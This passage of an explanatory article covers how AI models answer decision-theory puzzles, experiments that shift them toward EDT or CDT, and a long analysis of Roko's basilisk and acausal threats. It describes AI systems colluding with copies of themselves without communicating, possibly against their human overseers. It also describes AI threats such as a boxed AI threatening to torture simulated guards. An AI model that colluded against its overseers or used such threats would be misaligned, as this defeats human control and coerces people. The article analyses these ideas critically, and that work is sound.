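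Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used the dataset in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 and found that the trend had continued, with more capable models having attitudes more favourable to EDT. In a later comparison of Anthropic's models, the correlation between scores on the two kinds of question was 0.97, where 1 means the scores fall exactly on a rising straight line. Across models from all developers, it was about 0.8.

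Perhaps all models lean towards EDT and the better ones are better at working out what it recommends. The researchers who built the dataset tested this by comparing models that did equally well on capability questions about a given scenario. A model's overall capability still helped to predict which theory its choice would fit, which counts against this explanation. But the trend could still come from the training text, which may include a lot of writing from LessWrong, where one-boxing is popular. So the trend is only weak evidence that one-boxing is rational.

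A high EDT score doesn't mean that a model endorses EDT. According to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's evaluation report, Opus 4.7 answers no when asked directly whether it endorses EDT. The dataset's creators point out in the comments that EDT and FDT give the same answer to nearly all the questions. Only a few, such as XOR blackmail, separate EDT from updateless theories, so the overall score is weak evidence of whether a model would pay the blackmailer.

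The answers can also depend on how the question is asked. When researchers asked Claude Fable 5 which decision theory was correct, it chose FDT 100 times out of 100. But in another test a Fable model took both boxes by default, and took one only when the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think for itself.

Training can change these views as well. In one experiment, researchers used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher score, on the model Kimi K2.6. They had it play prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, in which cooperating in effect costs 1 point and gives the other player 2. They compared 16 attempts at a time and rewarded those that did better than average against the rest. Suppose eight of the attempts cooperate and eight defect:

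- each cooperator averages (7 × 1 − 8 × 1) / 15 ≈ −0.07 points
- each defector averages (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 ≈ 1.07 points

The training therefore strengthens defection, even though all 16 would get more if they cooperated. Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory when answering an open-ended question. On the dataset's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and two moved the other way. This supports Nguyen's concern that ordinary training could push models towards CDT by accident. But the researchers designed the games to make the effect easy to find, and they don't know how large it would be in commercial training.

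### Prompting models with ECL

In a second March 2026 post, *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (artificial superintelligence), kanad tested whether written principles based on ECL would change models' choices. kanad had AI models revise a version of Anthropic's published principles. One revision gave 10% credence to the existence of a cosmic host and another gave 90%. Models then read one revision, or neither, and responded to 30 fictional scenarios in which they could put human welfare first, reduce suffering, or follow the host's norms.

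With the 90% version, Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's norms 35% of the time, up from 18%, a change in about five of the 30 scenarios. With the 10% version, the figure fell by 15 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 shifted only 3 points towards the host's norms with the 90% version, or about one scenario. kanad ran most of the tests only three times, and AI models wrote the scenarios, so small differences mean little.

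To see whether Gemini was just reacting to talk of aliens, kanad wrote another set of principles without aliens or simulations, keeping only the reasoning about choosing policies. This moved Gemini 3 Pro further, by 25 points. kanad takes this as a sign that the model responds to the structure of the argument. However, the new version also left out an instruction to put preventing severe suffering first, which had turned some models away from the host's norms in at least one scenario. Gemini also misread the text in two recorded discussions with other models, treating the 10% version as though it expressed 90% confidence.

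kanad used the Newcomb-like dataset too. The 90% version moved Gemini 3 Pro's answers 29 points towards EDT and Claude Opus 4.5's 12 points, yet Opus 4.5 chose the host's norms only 4 points more often. A model can thus move towards EDT on the puzzles while remaining almost as reluctant to put a cosmic host's norms first. That is consistent with the theory, since EDT doesn't tell an agent whose interests to care about.

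### How models play

These tests all ask models for opinions or for choices in a story. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) instead had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and collected ten decisions at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected.

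| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switches sharply from never to always |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Rises more gradually from never to always |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never to always |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% for a score of 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices throughout, cooperating slightly more as the score rises |

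The six models in the first three rows all reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. Their written reasoning was mostly about getting the best result for themselves, and at high scores much of it resembled Hofstadter's superrationality. Even at a score of 100%, GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player's choice as something it couldn't affect, as in CDT.

Kundu and colleagues propose a model of this behaviour in which b is the probability that the other player will switch strategies if you do. It is zero for an independent opponent and one for an exact copy. Suppose the payoffs are those from the experiment with Kimi, and both players currently defect and get nothing. If you switch to cooperating, you expect b × 1 + (1 − b) × (−1) = 2b − 1 points, so you should switch if b is more than one half.

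But a similarity score isn't the same as b. Two models might agree on 95% of science questions and still make unrelated choices in a prisoner's dilemma. This difference had little effect on the models' choices in the experiment. Kundu and colleagues found that it hardly mattered which set of questions the score came from, and that Gemini and Claude responded even to scores based on random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told that a score existed but wasn't available. When models judged similarity by reading another model's reasoning, they consistently rated it as very similar to their own.

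This is a bad sign for ECL, in which agents have to estimate their correlation with strangers without being given a score. It also makes cooperative models easy to exploit. If DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT 5.4 mini both received a score of 100%, DeepSeek would cooperate and GPT would defect. Chan (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings*, argues that interactions without communication could be very important, so it is important to know how well models predict one another. In a comment on related work, Chan warns that a model which merely expects others to reason as it does may lose out to those that don't, and sees some evidence that GPT-5 has this weakness. Cooperation between different models may need quite advanced abilities as well as willingness.

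### Acting too early

Mistakes about decision theory could be hard to reverse. Nguyen argues that followers of CDT would preserve it in their successors, and she acknowledges that the same argument applies to other theories. If developers trained models to follow EDT and this turned out to be a mistake, the models might preserve EDT in their successors. They might also pay anyone who set up a case like XOR blackmail. The team says it wants careful reflection before anyone settles on a theory.

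More cooperation between AI systems isn't always good for people, because systems that cooperate with their copies without communicating could do so against the humans who oversee them. Nguyen and her colleagues expect that some developers may deliberately train models towards causal decision theory (CDT) to make them easier to control. They think this could be compatible with their own aims if it were limited to particular systems.

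Finnveden also worries that people or AI systems might rush to make binding commitments before their rivals do, and end up bound to carry out threats that leave everyone worse off. Another worry is that they might learn too much too soon and lose a reason to cooperate, as happened with the postal worker's prediction in the donation game. Finnveden suggests it might be best to keep early AI systems from thinking about these subjects until they and we are more competent.

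Thomas Larsen, who helped fund Nguyen's project, thought it might well make no progress, and it wasn't clear to him whether progress would be helpful on balance. He supported it because he trusted the team to think carefully about the trade-offs. The team has also considered working on a policy for how AI systems should handle requests about acausal interactions, so that the systems neither learn nor reveal anything harmful.

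## How is the argument known as Roko's basilisk supposed to work?

Roko's basilisk, as it is now called, is the best-known argument that merely thinking about acausal interactions could harm you. Roko, a user of the forum LessWrong, posted it on 23 July 2010. He argued that a future AI, built to do good, might punish people who had foreseen it and had not done enough to help create it. The argument has serious faults, which the next section sets out, and most people who discussed it on LessWrong rejected it. Much of its reasoning comes from the case for cooperating with distant agents, but with a punishment in place of the benefit.

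A basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT" used the word for an image that destroys the mind of anyone who sees it, and a commenter noticed the resemblance to Roko's post. By Roko's reasoning, reading the post could put you among the people the AI would punish.

### The premises

Roko was thinking of an AI that followed "coherent extrapolated volition". This was Yudkowsky's name for a hypothetical procedure that would pursue human goals while leaving room for moral progress. LessWrong's page *Roko's basilisk* (2015) quotes the central paragraph of the post. With its assumptions spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

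1. A very powerful and otherwise benevolent AI may come to exist. This is a forecast, so it needs no decision theory.
2. By its own values, things would have gone better if people had created it sooner. About 150,000 people die every day, and it might have saved many of them. This is a claim about ethics and also needs no decision theory.
3. Some people alive today can foresee the AI and work out how it would treat those who didn't help. They need to know which decision theory it follows, but they don't have to follow that theory themselves.
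4. Once it exists, the AI can tell who foresaw it and how much they gave. This needs only good records or good detective work.
5. If the AI were the kind that punishes people who foresaw it and held back, some of them would have expected this and given more. Even a follower of CDT might do so, because for her the punishment is a future effect of giving too little.
6. The AI therefore adopts a policy of punishing such people and carries it out. This needs a theory like FDT or UDT.
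7. So anyone who foresees the AI has reason to give everything she can. CDT and EDT agree, if she is confident that the AI will punish her otherwise. A follower of FDT would also ask whether the AI has a reason to punish only because people like her give in.

The sixth premise depends most on decision theory. By the time the AI exists, people have already given or not given. Punishing them uses resources and can't cause anyone to have given more, so an AI that followed CDT wouldn't do it. An AI that followed EDT would also have no reason to if it already knew what each person gave, since punishing them would be no further evidence about their gifts.

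Roko relied on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. On such a theory, someone who correctly predicts what the AI will do has in effect run part of its decision procedure in her head. If the procedure's output is "punish", that output also appeared in her prediction, years before anyone built the AI. An AI that followed UDT would reach a similar result by choosing the policy that looked best before it learned who had given. Roko wrote that the AI might have "precommitted" to punish people, but an ordinary commitment would come too late, because it would have to influence predictions made before the AI existed.

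Suppose 1,000 people foresee the AI. If they expect no punishment, 100 of them give, and if they expect it, 300 do. The AI gains 20 units from each gift and loses 1 unit for each person it punishes. A policy of punishing those who don't give therefore gains it 200 × 20 = 4,000 units and loses it 700. Once the gifts have been made, carrying out the punishment only loses the AI 700 units. If the policy would not have changed anyone's behavior, the AI would lose 900 units and gain nothing, so even an updateless AI would reject it.

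Roko saw that the more people give because they fear punishment, the more the AI has to gain from being the kind that punishes. He also thought that the AI would single out people who had considered this argument, since they were the most likely to predict its behavior accurately. People who ignored the subject could expect a pleasant future. The victims would be people already trying to reduce existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), perhaps the less generous half of them. Roko admitted that this would be unjust, but thought a utilitarian AI would commit this kind of injustice.

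### The quantum billionaire trick

The post's title was "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". Roko had described the burden a day earlier in *Public Choice and the Altruist’s Burden* (2010). If you give most of your money and time to a highly effective charity, you help billions of people by a tiny amount each, and they never notice. You also take a lot away from your partner, children and friends, who do notice and may punish you for it. He knew of someone important in the field whose partner wanted them to do less of this work for the sake of the relationship. Roko called it the fundamental theorem of social science that maximising average utility is not to the average person's advantage.

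Because Yudkowsky deleted the second post, most people know its contents only from later accounts. The fullest is the page *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a site hostile to LessWrong. According to this page, the trick was to firmly commit to giving all your winnings to AI research, and then buy a lottery ticket. On the many-worlds interpretation, if a quantum event picks the winner, every ticket wins in some branch. (Yudkowsky had used a similar lottery in an earlier LessWrong post, *The Anthropic Trilemma*.) In a few branches you become an enormous donor, and in the rest you lose only the price of the ticket and can go on living normally.

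The threat added to the burden, since an altruist who kept something back for her family now had to fear the AI as well as her family's complaints. Roko proposed that the ticket would deal with both problems, because committing to give away the winnings would count as doing your part. The post also involved acausal trade with unfriendly AIs in other branches. When a commenter asked whether he was actually doing all this, he answered "sure".

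The trick does less good than the word "billionaire" suggests. Suppose a $1 ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning $50 million. The average donation, weighted across branches, is 50 cents, so you would do more for AI research by donating the dollar, unless one huge gift achieves far more per dollar than many small ones. The ticket mainly shifts the burden onto the few counterparts who win. An AI that cared about how soon people built it would have little reason to accept the ticket in place of a real donation.

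### Threats without a message

LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* puts the threat in a more general form. Alice is deciding whether to leave a large sum of money to Bob, a program that will run after she has made her choice. Bob will do things she likes if she leaves him the money and things she dislikes if she doesn't. Alice knows this because she has read his source code, although Bob has never contacted her and does not yet exist.

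An acausal threat of this kind has three requirements:

- The threatener has to predict the target well enough to know that the threat would move her. Otherwise it may pay for punishments that gain it nothing.
- The target has to predict the threatener well enough for her forecast to depend on what it will really do. If she is only guessing, she will guess the same whether or not it punishes anyone, so it can save itself the trouble.
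- The threatener needs a commitment, or a decision theory that works like one, that makes it carry out the punishment even when it is too late to gain by it.

The two parties can be in different universes. In an example by the LessWrong user Mitchell Porter, Tom imagines an AI called Egbert that will torture puppies unless Tom buys the complete works of Robert Sheckley. In another universe, Egbert exists and has chosen to simulate someone just like Tom. Tom takes his daydream seriously and buys the books. The predictor in XOR blackmail isn't making an acausal threat in this sense, because she sends her target a letter.

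The table shows what each side gets when a future AI threatens one person. She loses 10 units if she helps, and the other figures are those used above for the AI. If the AI punishes her, she loses 100.

| | AI would punish a refusal | AI would not |
|---|---|---|
| She helps | She loses 10, AI gains 20 | She loses 10, AI gains 20 |
| She refuses | She loses 100, AI loses 1 | Neither gains or loses |

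If the threat works, she is 10 units worse off than if she had never thought of the AI. In the cooperation Oesterheld describes, each side offers the other a benefit, and both end up better off.

Cooperation and threats also differ in when an agent has to use its resources. A cooperator has to contribute her share every time cooperation succeeds. A threatener uses resources only when a threat fails and it has to carry out the punishment, so making threats takes few resources if the targets are sure to comply and many if they refuse.

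Threats also require more knowledge than ECL does. ECL relies on a general resemblance between reasoners, so nobody has to predict any particular stranger. A threat works only if the target can predict what one particular agent will do to people like her. If she knows too little about that agent, it has no reason to threaten her, whereas someone who knows too little about possible partners in ECL misses a chance to benefit.

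### Copies of the target

A powerful AI might arrive only after the people it wanted to punish had died. In the version on RationalWiki, the AI would then punish simulated copies of them, which it would also use to predict how they behaved. This version also assumes that you should care about what happens to your copy as you would about what happens to you. Many LessWrong users accepted something like this because they thought a person is a pattern of information that could run on different hardware. If you reject this assumption, the threat no longer appeals to your self-interest, though an altruist would still not want the copy to suffer.

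In a different version, you might already be the copy. Armstrong introduced this idea in February 2010, in a post called "The AI in a box boxes you". In the post, an AI locked in a computer tells its guard that unless he releases it, it will create many simulations of him in exactly this situation and torture them. If there are a million copies and one original, and none of them can tell which he is, each should be nearly certain that he is a copy. This threat arrives in a message, so it is not acausal, and it doesn't need an unusual decision theory. If the guard is one of the copies, refusing will cause his own torture, which CDT takes into account.

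A LessWrong post, *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, gives a version of the argument without the threat. In it, you ask yourself whether you should do all you can to create observers who are asking this same question and who will suffer terribly if they answer no. If you answer no, you may turn out to be an observer created by someone who answered yes. The post credits this argument to Roko, but according to RationalWiki, he did not use the idea that you might be the simulation.

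The post then compares two hypotheses. In the first, the world is as it appears, and perhaps one person in 10,000 ever thinks about this question. In the second, people who answered yes have filled the universe with simulated observers, nearly all of whom are thinking about it. The post uses Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, under which you should reason as if you were a random draw from all observers. You are then 10,000 times as likely to be considering the question if the second hypothesis is true. If you had given that hypothesis a one in a million chance, you should now give it about 1%.

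With the payoffs in the table, a self-interested follower of CDT would refuse even at 1%, because the expected punishment is 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is less than the 10 units she would lose by helping. The punishment would have to be more than ten times as bad to change her mind. The post's writer also had doubts about the probabilities. The same calculation would favour any hypothesis in which the universe is full of people thinking what you are thinking now. There may also be exactly one observer who is you on both hypotheses, in which case your thoughts are no evidence for either.

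### What happened after the post

Roko mentioned that the possibility had worried one person at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) enough to give them nightmares. Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, replied in an angry comment, calling Roko an idiot. Within about four hours he had deleted the post and its discussion, saying that it had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. He also banned the subject from the site, and the ban lasted until October 2015.

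Many people took the ban as proof that Yudkowsky believed the argument. He later said on Reddit that he had never thought Roko's version was correct, and that an AI following humanity's extrapolated values obviously wouldn't torture people for having heard of it. But he worried that somebody might find a variant that did work. He thought reading about such ideas could do nobody any good, so he saw no reason to take even a small risk. He was also shocked that Roko had published the idea despite thinking it might harm people who learned of it. Yudkowsky came to regard shouting at Roko as foolish and deleting the post as a huge mistake.

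The ban drew far more attention to the argument than the post had. It also kept LessWrong users from explaining what they thought of the argument, and for several years RationalWiki was the main source of information about it. In 2014 the magazine *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" and reported that at least some LessWrong members accepted its premises. There is little evidence that many people believed it. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong readers and former readers, 79% of the 1,606 people who answered the question said they had never felt anxious about the basilisk. About 9% said they had, and another 12% said they had only because they worried about everything. The respondents were self-selected, and someone can feel anxious about an argument without accepting it.

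Journalists have often described the basilisk as a way of frightening people into donating to AI research. The LessWrong writer Rob Bensinger pointed out in 2015 that Roko had meant the opposite. Roko claimed that an AI of the kind Yudkowsky had proposed would punish people who didn't help, and he concluded that nobody should build one. When a commenter remarked that such threats would send a mob with pitchforks to the Singularity Institute's gates, Roko answered that he was on the mob's side. He wanted the institute's researchers to choose a design that could not use threats against people who were trying to reduce existential risks. He left LessWrong after Yudkowsky's rebuke, and later wrote that he wished he had never come across these ideas.

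In *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* (2018), the anthropologist Beth Singler treats the argument as a case of implicit religion, in which people's secular commitments take a religious form. Her title refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is prudent because unbelievers risk infinite punishment. Roko's argument likewise includes an all-powerful judge, a demand for sacrifice and a kind of hell, and those who have never heard the argument are spared.

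At least one person was still thinking about the argument long after LessWrong lost interest in it. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that Ziz LaSota, who is associated with a group called the Zizians, had been preoccupied with it. She wrote on her blog that she had come to believe that a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world. This is nearly the reverse of Roko's threat, in which a friendly AI punishes people for not trying hard enough.

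## Do basilisk arguments fail, and does acausal cooperation fail with them?

People have rejected Roko's argument for several reasons. Some of these count only against threats. Others, if they work, also count against cooperating with agents we can't affect, so anyone who hopes to defend such cooperation has to be careful about which reasons she uses.

### Punishing people too late

The AI gains nothing by punishing people for what they have already failed to do. In a 2014 comment reproduced in LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky calls this the most blatant obstacle to the argument.

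He doesn't treat the objection as decisive, because the same argument supports defecting against your copy. If you still think you should cooperate with the copy, you accept that an act can be worth doing even though it causes nothing good, and an AI might reason the same way about punishment. An AI that chooses whole policies would judge punishment by whether a policy of punishing people would have been worth having.

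A commenter on *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* adds that an AI that believed in such threats would have to worry about its own future punishers. It would probably try to placate them rather than spend time on humans who died long ago, though the commenter allows that it might fear punishment for failing to punish us.

### Refusing to give in

Whether a policy of punishing people is worth having depends on how they respond to it. Suppose, as before, that if the target helps, she loses 10 units and the AI gains 20, and that if the AI punishes her, she loses 100 and the AI loses 1. Here, threatening someone means adopting a policy of punishing her if she doesn't help. The table compares two AIs, one that threatens only the people it expects to give in and one that threatens everybody.

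| | AI threatens only those it expects to give in | AI threatens everybody |
|---|---|---|
| She would give in | She loses 10, AI gains 20 | She loses 10, AI gains 20 |
| She would refuse | No threat, neither gains or loses | She loses 100, AI loses 1 |

Refusing is better against the first AI, and giving in is better against the second. But an AI that threatens someone who will refuse loses 1 unit and gains nothing, so an AI that predicts people well has no reason to make that threat. If its predictions are perfect, it never punishes anyone, because everyone it threatens gives in.

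Suppose the first AI predicts her correctly with probability a, whichever policy she has. On average, she loses 10 × a units if her policy is to give in and 100 × (1 − a) if it is to refuse. Refusing is better if a is more than 10/11, or about 91%. If the punishment were 10,000 units, a would have to be above 99.9%. This is a weakness in the case for refusing, since the punishments in these stories are usually extreme.

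An AI that can't tell people apart may still have no reason to threaten them. If a share p of them would give in, threatening each person is worth 20p − (1 − p) to the AI, which is positive only if p is more than 1/21, or about 5%. One commenter on *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* believes that nobody has ever changed their investment in AI because of the basilisk. If that is true and stays true, threatening everybody is a bad policy. But if each punishment used only 0.01 units, the AI would gain from threatening everybody even if only one person in 1,000 gave in.

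Yudkowsky thinks we should accept any acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail. In a comment quoted in RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, he says that on decision theories like his, rational agents also ignore "meta-blackmail threats". But according to LessWrong's page on the basilisk, nobody has formally described an equilibrium without blackmail, or proved either way whether followers of these theories would give in. The page adds that if they did give in, this would suggest that the theories weren't the right ones. That may be so, but if we judge the theories by whether they refuse blackmail, we can't also use them as independent support for refusing it.

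*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* argues that this standard rebuttal doesn't apply to the version in which you may already be a simulation. The danger there is a fact about the world, so there is no deal to refuse. But the simulations exist only if enough people decided to create them. If everyone who reasons alike decides not to, there are no simulations and nobody suffers. Nobody suffers if they all decide to create them either, but they waste a lot of resources. So if you take correlated decisions seriously, deciding not to create simulations is evidence that fewer of them exist. How much this helps depends on how strongly your decision is correlated with the decisions of the people who would create them.

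### Paying a dollar to avoid ruin

Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, thinks it can be absurd to refuse a blackmailer. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines a blackmailer who will keep a ruinous secret of yours for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good, but not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and you are certain that you will never face anything like this again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. He says that you should refuse according to FDT, because people who refuse seldom meet blackmailers. But he points out that you have already met one, so you can no longer avoid her.

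FDT does not always recommend refusing to pay. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer approaches only people she expects to pay. If she is wrong one time in 1,000, a policy of refusing loses $1,000 on average and a policy of paying loses about $1, so a follower of FDT would pay. A follower of FDT would refuse only if the blackmailer were wrong less than about once in a million times. Schwarz's objection would still apply to the rare person the blackmailer misjudged, who would accept ruin rather than pay $1, even though the policy of refusing had already failed to protect her from blackmail.

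As with the transparent boxes, each side can claim that its followers do better. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better. But people who refuse may do better over their whole lives, because blackmailers leave them alone. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other would accept.

In another of his cases, a man knows that having a child would make his life miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having the child, the man might well never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having the child, which leaves him with a much worse life than a follower of CDT would have.

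The AI in Roko's argument is in much the same position as this man. It gives something up now because, if agents like it didn't, it would have come into existence later or not at all. If Schwarz is right that the man should not have the child, then the AI should not punish anyone, and there is no threat to refuse. So although his criticism undermines one reason for resisting the basilisk, it also undermines the AI's reason for making the threat.

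Schwarz thinks we don't need FDT to explain why people resist blackmail. A follower of CDT who is proud enough will refuse to pay because she would rather suffer than submit, and blackmailers who know this will avoid her. Given the figures in the table, she would have to value her defiance at more than 90 units to refuse.

### Who commits first?

A threatener might try to make refusal useless by committing itself before the target does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents who choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in and who won't retaliate, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly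 throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver then has to swerve. But if both drivers do this at the same moment, they crash.

Which agent moves "first" depends on what each had learned about the other when it made its commitment, not on clock time. Someone who works out that a future AI has committed to punishing her, and only then considers what to do, has in effect moved second, even though the AI doesn't exist yet. If she had already settled on refusing, the AI would have to adapt instead. So each has a reason to commit early, before thinking much about it. Kokotajlo notes that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, which gives agents a reason to rush into that too.

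He is mainly worried about AI systems. Two of them might each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but disagree about what counts as bullying. One might think it means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In the earlier example with values A and B, 5/27 of the agents with values A switch under the Nash solution and 7/27 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. An agent with values B who insisted on 7/27 would think she was asking for her fair share, but an agent with values A who had committed to the Nash solution would punish her for it. Both would have done better to wait until they understood each other.

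Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early could make even such capable agents act before they are wise enough to foresee this. Costly fights are fairly rare among humans, but an AI that can alter its own code could make more drastic and more credible commitments than we can. He isn't certain that this is a big problem.

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races occur only between agents who respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose you and another person have to divide $10, you think $5 each is fair, and she will accept only $6 or more. Under his proposal, you would accept her demand with a probability slightly below 5/6. She can then expect slightly less than $5, so she gains nothing by insisting, however early she committed herself. You also get nothing when you refuse, but two people whose ideas of fairness differ slightly will still agree most of the time, whereas Kokotajlo's two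 AIs go to war. If someone offers only to refrain from hurting you, her fair share is presumably zero, so under the same rule you would refuse every time.

Nobody has shown that agents in a hurry would adopt such a rule, so the question remains open. In April 2025, a LessWrong post called *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an agent could resist outside influence by committing itself before simulating the other side. Its writer reported a potentially fatal flaw within days, and now hopes only that the proposal would stop small disagreements from escalating.

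Committing first helps Roko's AI only if people then adapt to its commitment. If they refuse anyway, it has committed itself to losing 1 unit for each of them. But people can't bind themselves as an AI might, and someone who resolves to refuse may give in after a sleepless night. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't actually commit to anything.

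### What can a person know about a future AI?

All of this assumes that people can tell what the AI would do. In his 2014 comment, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody, including him, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even if they tried. The best outcome for the AI is that people believe it will punish them, help it for that reason, and never find out it was bluffing.

In the earlier example of 1,000 people who foresee the AI, it gains 4,000 units from the 200 who give out of fear and loses 700 on punishments, which leaves 3,300. Suppose only a share s of the 200 can tell whether the AI is bluffing. If it bluffs, the others still give, so it gains 4,000 × (1 − s) and loses nothing on punishments. Punishing is therefore the better policy only if s is more than 17.5%, or at least 36 of the 200. If none of them can detect a bluff, the AI has no reason to punish anyone, however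 frightened they are.

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* (Raemon, 2023) makes the same point for readers anxious about the basilisk. Making a specific deal with an AI would require simulating it in great detail, and "a human vaguely imagining a hypothetical future AI does not count". Raemon would want at least a planet-sized brain before trying to make such a deal.

One reader of that post asked why the AI would need such knowledgeable targets, since punishing people might be worthwhile even if it made them only slightly more likely to help. The arithmetic partly supports this objection. If each punishment used 0.01 units rather than 1, s would only have to exceed 0.175%, and a very powerful AI might well be able to punish people using that little.

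Understanding an AI's argument for punishing people doesn't tell you whether the AI will act on it. A defender of the basilisk could say that you need to understand only this short argument, which is no more complicated than Roko's, and that you can do so without modeling the AI's whole mind. But you can also understand the argument for bluffing, and you have no way of knowing which one the AI would follow. Your guess would be the same whether the AI would punish or bluff, so s is zero for someone in that position, and reducing the resources punishment takes doesn't change the result.

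This is the best reason for people not to worry, but it doesn't apply to advanced AI systems. Another commenter on Raemon's post agreed with Yudkowsky that threats between humans and AIs probably don't work, but was "pretty worried" about what happens once advanced AI exists, whether or not it has the goals its makers intended. Such systems might predict one another well enough for acausal threats to work.

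Raemon reports that about once a month, a new LessWrong user writes in distress about the basilisk or something like it. Further explanation seldom satisfies them, because they then think of a case it didn't cover. Raemon suspects that by then the anxiety often has little to do with the argument, and recommends sleep, exercise, friends and, if necessary, a therapist. Raemon also knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously and aren't worried about threats.

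### Many possible AIs

A standard objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, and one of them might punish you for worshipping another. A commenter on *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* thinks the basilisk has the same problem, since it is easy to imagine being brought back and punished for failing to pursue many different goals. One AI might punish you for not helping to create it, and a rival AI might punish you for helping.

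Let p be the probability that an AI will punish you if you don't help but not if you do, and let q be the probability that an AI will punish you if you help but not if you don't. If the punishment loses you L units and helping loses you 10, you should help only if

(p − q) × L > 10

If L is 100, p has to exceed q by more than 10 percentage points, and nobody has given a good reason to think it does. If L is a billion, p only has to exceed q by more than one in 100 million. If q were larger than p by the same margin, you should be willing to give up 10 units to avoid helping. So when the punishment is extreme enough, the right choice depends on the difference between two tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate.

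The two probabilities need not be equal, but an AI's desire to exist isn't a reason to think that p is larger. A defender of the basilisk will say that it is, because an AI that wants to exist has an obvious motive to punish people who didn't help it, whereas we seem to have to invent a motive for one that punishes people who did. But if only one of two rival AIs will come to exist, helping the first makes the second less likely, so the second has as much reason to threaten you for helping the first as the first has to threaten you for not helping it.

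Humans could make threats too. One reader of *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* joked that people who feared the AI should have held out for a better deal by threatening to build a paperclip maximiser out of spite unless the AI went far out of its way to please them. Another LessWrong user mentioned Rolf Nelson's idea that people could commit to creating thousands of AIs that would simulate this situation and punish any AI that tortured people in it. Someone replied that this would mean creating minds in order to punish them, which is what the basilisk's critics object to.

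The objection doesn't show that p equals q, so an agent who maximises expected value and sets no limit on how bad an outcome can be still has to estimate the difference. She is as vulnerable here as she is to Pascal's mugging. The objection is more useful to someone who already thinks such tiny, unreliable estimates shouldn't determine what she does.

### Would a benevolent AI do this?

Roko's AI is supposed to share humanity's values, but most people think it is wrong to torture someone for failing to donate. Yudkowsky puts the probability that a friendly AI would do this at about zero. He says that if he had expected a particular design to do it, he would have built a different AI.

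Roko had already answered that a utilitarian AI would accept the injustice. If 150,000 people die every day, an AI that could prevent those deaths would save about 6,250 people by arriving an hour sooner. If it counted only total welfare, it might accept punishing 700 people to achieve this, provided the punishments weren't far worse than death. So the objection works only if the AI also cares about something like fairness. Yudkowsky's second point, that people can choose another design, doesn't depend on this, and Roko agreed with it.

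Later versions of the argument no longer assume that the AI is benevolent, only that it wants to exist. This avoids the first point but not the second, because somebody still has to build the AI. People who ignore the threat have no reason to choose a design that would punish them, and if nobody builds such a design, the threat can't be carried out. But that requires every capable developer to cooperate, since one frightened or careless group might be enough to build it.

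### Offers and threats

Anyone who wants to refuse threats but still cooperate with distant agents has to explain how a threat differs from an offer. The payoffs alone don't distinguish them. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. Both sides do better if the victim gives in than if the threatener carries out the threat.

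One LessWrong user had met two people who, rather than fearing punishment from a future AI, hoped it would reward them for projects that made its creation more likely. Suppose the AI would give each person who helped it 30 units. The table compares the target's outcomes under a threat and under this offer.

| | She helps | She refuses | The AI has no policy about her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Loses 10 | Loses 100 | 0 |
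| Offer | Gains 20 | 0 | 0 |

In both cases, helping is better for her than refusing. The cases differ in how her options compare with the default, shown in the last column. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* defines blackmail as leaving someone with two options, both worse for them than the default. A trade gives them an option that is better than the default.

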